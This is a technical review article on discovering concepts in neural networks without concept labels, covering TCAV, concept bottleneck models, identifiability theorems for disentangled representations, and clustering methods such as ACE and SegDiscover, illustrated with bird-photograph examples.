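# Discovering concepts in neural networks without concept labels

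## What a concept is when nobody labels it

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that describes what a neural network does in terms of properties people recognise, such as "striped" or "has a long beak", instead of pixels or single neurons. Its early methods needed people to choose the concepts and label examples of them. In concept discovery, an algorithm searches the network's activations or the data for recurring units without using concept labels, and people decide afterwards whether a unit deserves a name. In place of labels, each method relies on an assumption about what concepts are like, and the methods differ mainly in this assumption.

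A network that identifies bird species from photographs may depend on the colour of the wings, the shape of the beak, both, or something other than the bird, such as the branch it sits on. One older way to find out is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly the output reacts to it. If the map highlights the head, we still can't tell whether the beak's shape or its colour mattered. People also read such maps poorly. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 online workers had to judge whether a classifier depended on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. With saliency maps, 52% of them judged correctly, which is close to chance. When given scores for the two concepts, they were almost always right.

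### Three forms of concept

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. The list at a chosen layer is the image's embedding, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Images that look alike tend to have nearby embeddings, at least in the later layers of large image classifiers. One can also embed part of an image, such as a bird's beak, by cutting it out, enlarging it to the usual input size and passing it through the network by itself.

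The literature gives a concept one of three forms. The first is a direction in embedding space. If a vector $v$ stands for "hooked beak" and $a$ is the embedding of a photograph, the product $v \cdot a$ measures how strongly the photograph shows a hooked beak. Some properties may need more than one direction. Wing colour, for example, has no single scale from less to more. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes how labelled data sets split it into yes-or-no labels for red, brown and so on. A discovery method can instead represent a concept by a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. The experiments in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) support this approach, since the concepts they found took up several dimensions.

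A concept can also be a cluster. If we cut many bird photographs into segments and embed each segment, those that show hooked beaks may group together in one region of the embedding space. The concept is then that group, and a new segment either belongs to it or does not.

The remaining form is the latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain the data. A model might include one number for the curvature of the beak and another for the darkness of the wings, and treat each photograph as partly the product of these numbers. Their values must be inferred from the photograph, with varying confidence.

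These forms of concept overlap. The line from the average embedding to a cluster's centre is a direction, and a statistical model can treat cluster membership as a latent variable.

### Two methods that start from labels

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector and a procedure that uses it, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether hooked beaks matter to the output "hawk". She collects pictures of hooked beaks (30 were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random pictures, and computes the embeddings of both. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The concept activation vector $v$ is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points towards the hooked beaks.

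The next step measures what a small move along $v$ does to the output. Write $h(a)$ for the network's score for "hawk" given the embedding $a$. The sensitivity for one photograph is the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v ,$$

and the TCAV score is the fraction of hawk photographs for which $S$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a slight push towards "hooked beak" would raise the hawk score in nine photographs out of ten. It does not measure by how much, because only the sign of $S$ counts.

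Any set of pictures, even an arbitrary one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The method is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the linear classifier with a faster computation and produces similar explanations.

TCAV inspects a finished network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts into the network. They resized one layer so that it had as many units as there were labelled concepts, and trained each unit to predict one of them. The network then has the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image $x$ to concept values and $f$ maps those values to a species. Nothing else about the image reaches $f$. In the joint version, training minimises

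$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

the error on the species $y$ plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concept labels $c_j$. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a straight beak for a hooked one can overwrite that value and watch the prediction change.

The bird task uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, so the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. The joint model's average error on the concepts was about 3%.

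### What the labels cost and what they miss

The first problem with concept labels is the work of producing them. The original CUB data set records 312 attributes for every photograph, or about 3.7 million entries, and it is small by current standards. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) identifies this human labour as the main limit on scaling labelled approaches. Language models can now write some of the labels, which reduces the work, but the list of concepts still comes from outside the network.

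The labels also reflect the vocabulary and mistakes of the people who wrote them. Each CUB photograph had one labeller, a crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues smoothed out these differences by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets that label. The smoothed labels no longer describe individual photographs, and Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that they agree with the original per-photograph annotations on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A network that recognises the species can get every smoothed label right without detecting the beak, so the 3% concept error is weaker evidence that the network has learned the concepts.

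The choice of examples matters in the same way for TCAV. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), reports a comparison of concept vectors computed for the same word in the same network, but from different sets of pictures. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

The most serious objection to labelled concepts is that the network may not use them. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-photograph attributes alone, without the images, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. Noise in the annotations explains part of the gap, and an image can hold finer evidence than a yes-or-no label, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. Still, much of the concept models' accuracy seems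 to rest on information that the named attributes do not express.

A person who tests only the concepts she thought of will miss the others. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a standard image classifier, where the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures checked afterwards, but few analysts would have thought to collect pictures of jerseys first.

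A list of concepts that a classifier uses can still be insufficient to predict its output. Yeh and colleagues construct an example, adapted here to birds. Suppose a classifier answers "species A" exactly when a bird has either dark wings or a hooked beak but not both, and each property occurs in half of all birds, independently of the other. Someone who knows only the wing colour can do no better than guess the output, although the classifier uses wing colour every time.

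### No concept labels is not the same as no supervision

TCAV is a post-hoc method, which extracts concepts from a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model is a built-in method, which trains the network to predict through its concepts. Both kinds of method also have versions that need no concept labels. Post-hoc methods do not change the network's accuracy, but Poeta and colleagues point out that these methods cannot guarantee that the network uses the concepts they extract. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the CUB attributes from an ordinary network and got about 91% right, compared with 97% for the bottleneck model. Poeta and colleagues take the 91% as a sign that the network had learnt many of the concepts. That seems generous, since absent attributes far outnumber present ones in CUB and a classifier gets much of such a score by answering "absent".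 Built-in methods ensure that the prediction uses the concepts, but they require training a new network and sometimes reduce accuracy.

"Unsupervised" in this literature usually means only that nobody labelled the concepts. Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), the method Ghorbani and colleagues used to find the jerseys, clusters segments from images of a single class, so it needs class labels to select the images. It also measures the segments' similarity inside a network trained on class labels. Invertible concept-based explanation (ICE), which factorises activations, trains a simple classifier on the extracted concepts, using the original network's outputs as targets.

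The self-explaining network, an early built-in method, learns from class labels alone. One part of it extracts concept values, another computes a relevance score for each, and the prediction is the sum of the values weighted by their scores. Sinha and Zhang describe the class labels in such a model as weak supervision for the concepts. This is fair, because a label like "red-winged blackbird" pushes training towards wing colour even though nobody has labelled the wings. A few methods, mostly image generators, learn from images without any labels.

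### Some probability and some causation

A latent-variable model describes how data could have come about. It has a prior $p(z)$, which states how likely each value of the latent variables $z$ is before anyone sees an image, and a likelihood $p(x \mid z)$, which states how likely an image $x$ is given those values. For birds, $z$ might hold wing colour and beak shape. The posterior reverses the direction and states which values are plausible given the image:

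$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\, p(z)}{p(x)} .$$

If a leaf hides the beak, the posterior is narrow for wing colour and wide for beak shape. The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, $p(x)$, sums over every possible $z$, and nobody can compute that sum exactly when a neural network defines the likelihood.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) works around this with two networks. The encoder takes an image and outputs an approximate posterior $q(z \mid x)$, usually a mean and a variance for each latent variable. The decoder takes a sample from $q$ and tries to reconstruct the image. Training adjusts both so as to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the right-hand side of

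$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The two sides differ by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$, so the bound is tight when the approximate posterior equals the true one. No term in the formula ties the first latent variable to wings or the second to beaks. Yeh and colleagues therefore note the need for an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a method to some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

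Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B),$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, and $H(A \mid B)$ the uncertainty that is left once $B$ is known. Suppose there are two equally common species, one always with red wings and the other always with brown. Wing colour then carries one bit of information about the species, which is all there is to know. If half the birds of each species had red wings, it would carry none. Some discovery methods maximise the mutual information between a latent variable and the image, or between a latent variable and the prediction.

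A concept can have high mutual information with the output without causing it. If hooked beaks and dark wings usually occur together, both are informative about the output even if the classifier depends only on the wings. The distribution $p(y \mid c)$ describes the output $y$ among cases where the concept happens to have the value $c$. The notation $do(c)$ means that someone sets the concept to $c$ without changing its usual causes, for instance by redrawing the beak and keeping the wings, and $p(y \mid do(c))$ is the resulting distribution of the output.

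Koh and colleagues, who also graded knee x-rays for arthritis, stress that their interventions change a concept's value in the model, not in the patient. In their example, swelling may predict arthritis well. Changing the model's value for swelling changes its diagnosis, but causing a knee to swell would not give the patient arthritis.

### The families of methods

The table sorts the discovery methods by the assumption that replaces the labels. Many published methods combine two of the families.

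| Family | What it takes a concept to be | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | A group of image segments or embeddings that lie close together | A trained network and images, often of one class | Groups of examples, often with a score for each group's importance to the class |
| Factorisation | A direction that, combined with a few others, rebuilds the activations | A trained network's activations on many images | A set of directions and the strength of each in every image |
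| Bayesian graphical models | A latent variable that helped to produce the embeddings | Embeddings of images and their parts, sometimes with the network's predictions | A distribution of embeddings for each concept and a posterior over concepts for each image |
| Generative models | A latent variable that controls some visible property of an image | Images, often without any labels | An image generator whose latent variables one can vary one at a time |
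| Causal constraints | A variable whose change alters the prediction | Images and a classifier, or images and class labels | Latent variables with an estimate of their effect on the output |
| Interpretability requirements in training | A unit inside the network that meets stated conditions, such as sparsity | Images and class labels | A new classifier, with concept values and their relevance for each prediction |

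## Why unlabelled data alone do not determine the concepts

When a VAE learns to reproduce photographs, many other sets of latent variables would have reproduced them equally well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such alternatives always exist for models with independent latent variables. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables encodes at most one generative factor (a variable, such as colour or position, that produced the data). The theorem implies that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from images alone unless it has an inductive bias that suits the data.

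### The theorem and its simplest case

Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ stand for the factors, with $d > 1$, and suppose they are independent, so that their density is the product $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, each mapping the set of possible values of $z$ onto itself, for which

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u$$

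and

$$P(z \leq u) = P(f(z) \leq u) \quad \text{for every } u .$$

The condition on the derivatives means that every new variable $f_i(z)$ depends on every old factor. The condition on the probabilities means that the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old factors, so they are also independent.

Two factors are enough to see how this can happen. Take pictures of birds that differ only in colour $c$, from pale to dark, and in size $s$. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose they are independent standard normal variables. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

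$$u_1 = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

A bird of average size that is one standard deviation darker than average has coordinates $(1, 0)$ before the rotation and $(0.71, 0.71)$ after it. The joint density of $c$ and $s$ is proportional to $e^{-(c^2 + s^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves distances. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard normal variables, like $c$ and $s$.

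Suppose one decoder draws a bird from its colour and size, and another rotates $u_1$ and $u_2$ back to colour and size before drawing the bird in the same way. The two models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but in the rotated model, raising $u_2$ by one makes the bird both 0.71 darker and 0.71 larger. Rotating by any other angle also leaves the pictures and their frequencies unchanged, and every angle except multiples of 90 degrees mixes the factors. An algorithm given only the pictures has equal evidence for all these models. If its output is disentangled with respect to colour and size, it is entangled with respect to $u_1$ and $u_2$. People would call colour and size the real factors, but they would be using knowledge that is not in the pictures.

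The theorem also covers factors that are not normal. Locatello and colleagues convert each factor to a standard normal variable, rotate, and convert back. If colour and size were uniform between 0 and 1, a bird at $(0.84, 0.50)$ would become $(1, 0)$ on the normal scale, $(0.71, 0.71)$ after the rotation, and $(0.76, 0.76)$ back on the original scale. The new variables would again be uniform and independent.

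Their proof assumes the factors are independent, though they expected the result to extend to dependent ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that the problem arises with any prior $p(z)$ that does not depend on an additional observed variable.

### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem concerns what data can guarantee, so existing methods might still succeed in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE, each with an added penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The beta-VAE, for example, gives extra weight to the KL term of the ELBO. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) per combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture.

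The images were mostly simple shapes or single objects with known factors, so the researchers could score every model, which they did using six metrics. The mutual information gap, for instance, compares the two latent variables that are most informative about each factor. A large gap means that a single variable carries most of the information about that factor.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting could outscore one with a good setting because of its seed. No method was consistently best, although the researchers had fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, and one method might have done better with other values.

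Good runs are also hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between the disentanglement scores and quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the ELBO. They also tried choosing settings on a data set with known factors and reusing them on a different one. These settings did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The figure fell to 54.9% when the score changed as well. When the data set and score stayed the same and only the seed changed, it was still only 80.7%, and choosing settings this way requires labels for that data set.

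Stronger penalties generally made the latent variables sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods stronger penalties made the means more correlated.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. It also reported that the scores do not always identify the same models as disentangled.

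### A further variable observed with each image

A model is identifiable if the data determine its latent variables, usually up to reordering and rescaling. Researchers studied identifiability before VAEs existed, in independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent sources from mixtures of them, such as voices from the recordings of several microphones. If each mixture is a weighted sum and the sources are not normally distributed, the mixtures determine the sources. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can be any invertible function, and the mixtures do not determine the sources, for the same reason that the data do not determine colour and size.

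Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, get around this by recording an auxiliary variable $u$ with each observation. It can be the time of the recording, the previous observations or almost anything else that is available. They train a classifier to tell real pairs of observation and $u$ from pairs in which they have randomised $u$. Khemakhem and colleagues built the same idea into a VAE, which they call the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Its prior depends on $u$, and the latent variables must be independent once $u$ is known:

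$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u).$$

To see why this helps, let $u$ be the island where the bird was photographed. Colour has variance 1 on island A and 4 on island B, while size has variance 1 on both. The covariance of the rotated variables is half the difference between the two variances, so it is zero on island A and 1.5 on island B. A model that requires independence on every island therefore excludes the rotation.

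Not every difference between the islands removes the ambiguity. If the birds of island B are darker on average but vary just as much, the rotated variables stay independent on both islands. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that normal variables stay mixed whenever only their means change. To exclude nonlinear re-mixings as well, their theorem requires $nk + 1$ suitably different values of $u$, where $n$ is the number of latent variables and $k$ is the number of statistics of each variable that $u$ can change. For two latent variables whose means and variances both change, it requires five islands.

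In a simulation with five sources and 40 values of $u$, Khemakhem and colleagues matched each recovered variable to its best counterpart among the true ones and found an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants from the disentanglement literature failed on the same data. The researchers had designed the simulation to meet the theorem's assumptions. They also withdrew their claim for discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

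The island helps only because the distributions of colour and size differ between islands, so it carries information about both. It is still not a concept annotation, since it does not state the colour or size of any bird, and a camera can record it without human effort.

If $u$ is the species instead, someone has to supply class labels, and independence within each class becomes doubtful. For example, male red-winged blackbirds are darker and larger than the females, so colour and size are dependent within the species, contrary to the iVAE's assumption.

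### Comparing classes

The more recent *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses class labels as the extra information. It starts from the observation that children learn concepts by comparing kinds of things. For example, a shark and a turtle both live in the ocean, but only the turtle has a shell. In the paper's model, each class affects the distribution of only some concepts. The algorithm must infer which ones, and it favours solutions with few links between classes and concepts.

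Their theorem for pairs of classes shows that the concepts belonging to only one class can be separated from all the concepts of the other. To recover every class-dependent concept individually, the classes must satisfy a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and at least one of the others has each remaining concept. Suppose the concepts are hooked beak, dark wings and webbed feet. If one species has a hooked beak and dark wings, and another has dark wings and webbed feet, the pair meets the condition for "hooked beak" because the second species lacks only that concept. Concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, can be recovered only as a group unless further assumptions hold.

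Zheng and colleagues give an example where the condition fails. If all dog breeds bark and are furry, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur. The guarantees for pairs of classes still hold for the traits that do differ. This is an advantage over theorems that require every concept to satisfy the same condition.

In their simulations, models recovered the true concepts better when the data met the structural conditions. For photographs of clothing, the researchers assessed the concepts visually, by varying one latent variable at a time and inspecting the resulting images. For pullovers, they named three of the variables "sleeve length", "torso length" and "shoulder width". These names are plausible, but people can often find a name for a visible change after seeing it. In photographs of human faces, some concepts stayed entangled.

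Zheng and colleagues describe their results as coming from observational data alone, although the estimation uses each example's class. How similar these class labels are to concept labels depends on the classes. If a species lacks only the hooked beak, its photographs can serve as negative examples of hooked beaks, much like those an analyst would collect for TCAV. Broad classes that differ in many ways at once are less like concept labels and give weaker guarantees.

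### Data filtered by concept

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, do not assume independence but need data selected in a particular way. They assume that an image is $x = f(z)$ for some unknown, possibly very nonlinear function $f$ that gives different images for different $z$. The simplest kind of concept is again a direction $a$, now in the space of $z$, and its value is $a \cdot z$. All points with the same value $b$ form an affine subspace, a flat set that need not pass through the origin. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If the darkness of plumage were such a concept in three dimensions, the points $z$ for images with the same darkness would lie on one plane, and those for images with darker plumage on a parallel one.

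The data consist of one unfiltered collection of images and several collections filtered by concept. A collection might contain mainly dark birds, for example. The filter can be imprecise, with normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p(z)$ is the density in the unfiltered collection and $p_C(z)$ the density after filtering for the value $b$, then

$$\log p_C(z) - \log p(z) = -\frac{(a \cdot z - b)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

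Everything about the image other than the concept has cancelled out, so a classifier that distinguishes filtered from unfiltered images must compute a function of $a \cdot z$ alone. Comparing several filtered collections recovers the concept's values up to shift and scale.

For $n$ such concepts, the theorem requires at least $n + 1$ filtered collections in addition to the unfiltered one. For any two concepts, some collection must be filtered on one but not the other. If the images depend on a thousand latent variables and we want only five concepts, seven collections are usually enough, whereas most earlier results would require about a thousand. In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true values.

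This extra information is the closest to a concept label. The algorithm does not need to know which concepts each collection was filtered on, but a person or process that responds to those concepts must have done the filtering. A folder of mostly dark birds is therefore a set of noisy annotations for "dark". Similarly, in their experiment on a language model, Rajendran and colleagues chose the concept of truthfulness in advance and represented it by pairs of true and false answers.

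### What several of these results have in common

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, place nonlinear ICA, the iVAE and much of causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from raw data, in one framework. An observed attribute $a$, such as an environment or an experimental treatment, changes the distribution of latent concepts $c$, and the concepts generate the image. The central quantity is the log ratio

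$$\Delta_a(c) = \log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0),$$

which compares attribute $a$ with a reference attribute $a_0$. With islands as attributes, it measures how much more common a bird of a given colour and size is on one island than on the reference island. If two models fit the images from every island, some re-mixing $\tau$ turns the concepts of one model into those of the other, and it must preserve these ratios: $\Delta'_a(c) = \Delta_a(\tau(c))$. The concepts are identifiable to the extent that this equation limits $\tau$.

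The framework also covers cases where the attributes vary too little. Suppose the islands differ only in the average colour and size of their birds, and these differences point in enough directions. Then $\tau$ must be affine (a linear map plus a shift), which rules out nonlinear re-mixings but still permits our 45-degree rotation. If there are only two islands, and one has darker and larger birds on average, the data determine only one combination of the two factors, "dark and large". Extra information can therefore make a variable identifiable without making it a concept that people would name.

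Whether the attribute is a label depends on what it records. Yi and colleagues call several of their settings weakly supervised. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise notes that one can interpret auxiliary variables, interventions and even labels for a later task as weak supervision on the concepts. This seems right for all four approaches, because an attribute unrelated to the concepts could not help to identify them. In practice, the attributes differ in how much work someone must do to produce them. A timestamp takes no extra work, while a collection filtered by concept may take as much as labelling.

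### Real data have structure

The theorem concerns arbitrary data and arbitrary models, but real images come from a world with regularities, and neural networks learn some functions more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that success requires inductive biases that select particular solutions and also match the process that produced the data.

Some biases of this kind are enough to determine the concepts without any labels. In the earlier example, the birds' colour and size are uniform between 0 and 1, so their possible values fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where the two coordinates are dependent because at the extreme of one the other can take only a single value. The re-mixing in the theorem has to bend the square to keep the distribution unchanged. If we know that the mixing is linear, we can exclude such bending,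 and the data determine colour and size as in linear ICA. Zheng and colleagues list other helpful restrictions from earlier work, for instance that each pixel depends on only one object.

The linearity assumption in post-hoc methods has some support. Rajendran and colleagues cite experiments in which vision and language models represent many human-defined concepts as directions in embedding space. But linear ICA also requires independent sources, and real concepts often occur together, as webbed feet and water do.

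The experiment with 12,600 models is evidence against the more general idea that ordinary networks and images supply enough structure to determine the factors. All these models had the same architecture, and the images were highly structured. If the architecture and images had determined the factors, different random seeds should have led to similar scores, but they did not. The experiment covered only small VAEs and simple images, so it does not settle what larger networks learn from richer data.

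The theorem does not cover most post-hoc methods because they rely on class labels, but these labels often do not single out one concept. If one species is both darker and larger than another, a network can separate them by colour, by size or by a mixture of the two.

The results that restore identifiability assume that the model can represent the true process, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* leaves the case where it cannot to future work. For example, an iVAE trained on photographs of blackbirds with species as its auxiliary variable leaves out the bird's sex, which affects both colour and size. Its latent variables might still reproduce the photographs well, but the theorem would give no reason to think that either one is colour or size.

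## Clustering image segments and embeddings

Clustering methods take their inductive bias from a trained network. They assume that two pieces of an image show the same concept if the network gives them similar embeddings. Most of these methods use k-means, which takes embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a chosen number of clusters $K$, and looks for the centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k} \lVert a_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

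K-means assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Rotating the embedding space preserves all distances, so the 45-degree rotation from the VAE example would not change the clusters. Stretching one axis can change them, so the result depends on how far apart the network happens to place things that differ in colour, shape or anything else.

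### The steps of ACE

ACE, the method that found the basketball jerseys, explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network, for 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For police vans, the steps are:

1. Take 50 pictures of police vans and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three resolutions should capture objects, parts and textures. They give about 7,250 segments in total.
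2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and compute its embedding at a late layer.
3. Run k-means with $K = 25$ and keep the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Discard the rare clusters. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the pictures, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since 40 is less than 50.)
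5. Use the segments of each surviving cluster as the examples of a concept and compute its TCAV score.

Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so it forms a lasting cluster, while grass that appears in only one picture does not. TCAV then gave asphalt a low score and ranked the tyres and the police logo among the most important concepts.

To check the scores, Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from 1,000 new images. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Some clusters looked incoherent, but none was among the five most important for its class. In a small test, people found the clusters coherent.

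### Concepts that are not regions

ACE can find only concepts that occupy a connected patch of the image. Colour sometimes does. For example, one of ACE's clusters consisted of plain blue segments. But the colour of a wing occupies the same pixels as its shape and texture, so no segment contains the colour alone.

Relations between parts are even harder to capture. Recognizing that a bird's beak is longer than its head requires having both parts in the same segment, or at least knowing their sizes. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that resizing segments discards their scale and can distort their proportions.

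Ghorbani and colleagues tested how much the arrangement of parts matters by pasting examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network recognised more than 80% of these images for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Zebra stripes, for instance, were enough for the network to predict "zebra" without the animal's outline. Arrangement may have mattered in the classes where recognition failed, but ACE's concepts cannot represent it.

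### What similar embeddings have in common

Which image segments count as similar depends on the network layer used to compare them. Earlier layers better capture similarity in colour and texture, and later layers similarity between objects, so Ghorbani and colleagues chose a layer as a compromise. Their method, ACE, still returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues do not settle whether the network distinguishes the three or the clustering split one concept.

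Embeddings can also be close for reasons unrelated to meaning. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) clusters the vocabulary of language models and filters out groups made up mostly of reserved or untrained tokens. These tokens cluster tightly only because training has not given them a meaning. In ACE, stretching and padding the segments probably causes similar errors. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the resulting images differ from natural photographs, so their embeddings may not reflect how the network normally represents the same parts.

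### One cluster per segment

K-means puts every segment in exactly one cluster. Suppose wings are either red or brown and either pointed or rounded, with all four combinations equally common. Let colour be $-1$ or $1$ on one axis of the embedding space, and shape $-2$ or $2$ on another. With $K = 2$, splitting the wings by shape leaves each at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, while splitting them by colour leaves a squared distance of 4. K-means minimises this distance, so it splits by shape, and both clusters mix red and brown wings. With $K = 4$, it returns one cluster for each combination, such as "red and pointed", so no cluster contains all the red wings.

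ACE segments images at three resolutions, which only partly makes up for assigning each segment to a single cluster. A wheel and the whole van can belong to different clusters because they are different segments, but a red, pointed wing is one segment, so it can't belong to both a cluster for red things and a cluster for pointed things. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) contrasts this limit of clustering with sparse autoencoders, a kind of factorisation in which one input can activate several features.

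Researchers must also choose the number of clusters, $K$. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 by default instead of 25. One common way to choose is the elbow method, which increases $K$ until the clustering error stops falling quickly. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used it to choose 1,000 clusters for embeddings of individual tokens (words or image patches) and 50 for embeddings of whole inputs. Another is the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan et al., 2022) tried both methods on word embeddings, but neither gave reliable results.

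One can also choose the $K$ that performs best on some task. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (2024) compared 3, 5 and 7 clusters and found that 5 worked best for locating objects. This comparison requires images in which someone has marked the objects, so the choice of $K$ depends on annotations.

### SegDiscover: whole scenes without class labels

K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in width. Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022), in *SegDiscover*, argue that concepts don't fit this description, because some concepts have much more widely spread embeddings than others. Spectral clustering can find groups that are not round by following chains of neighbouring points, but applying it to every segment would take too much computation. They therefore first run k-means with far too many clusters, usually 200, and then group the cluster centres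 by spectral clustering.

SegDiscover also doesn't need class labels. Its encoder learned from unlabelled ImageNet images through self-supervised training, and the images it explains show whole scenes, such as streets. The method cuts each image into segments, merges very small or ragged ones with a neighbour of similar hue, and clusters the segments' embeddings. It then gives each pixel its segment's cluster as a provisional label.

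These provisional labels contain errors, because a piece of grey wall can look like sky without its surroundings. Huang and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the labels from the whole image. This network uses the surroundings to correct some of the labels, and it assigns a concept to every pixel.

On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, the researchers set the number of concepts to 27, the number of labelled categories, and matched each concept to the category that covered most of its pixels. For each category, they divided the area where concept and label overlap by the total area covered by either. SegDiscover averaged 14.3% across categories, compared with 11.8% for the best earlier method they tested and 11.6% for SegDiscover without the second network. SegDiscover's average fell to 10.1% with an encoder trained on class labels.

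An overlap of 14% is low, though part of the mismatch comes from reasonable differences in how categories are divided. SegDiscover separated faces from skiers, although both are labeled "person". With only 27 concepts, each such split leaves some other category without its own concept.

Huang and colleagues also propose the method for inspecting any encoder. For this purpose, the clusters from before the refinement seem to be safer evidence. The second network starts from the encoder but changes its weights, so its concept maps no longer exactly describe the original encoder.

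### Subspaces in place of centres

Both ACE and SegDiscover segment the image without using the network, so their segments need not be units that the network distinguishes. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, instead clusters the activations of a convolutional layer. These activations form a grid of feature vectors, one for each location in the image, and MCD clusters the vectors directly, so it has no segments to resize or pad.

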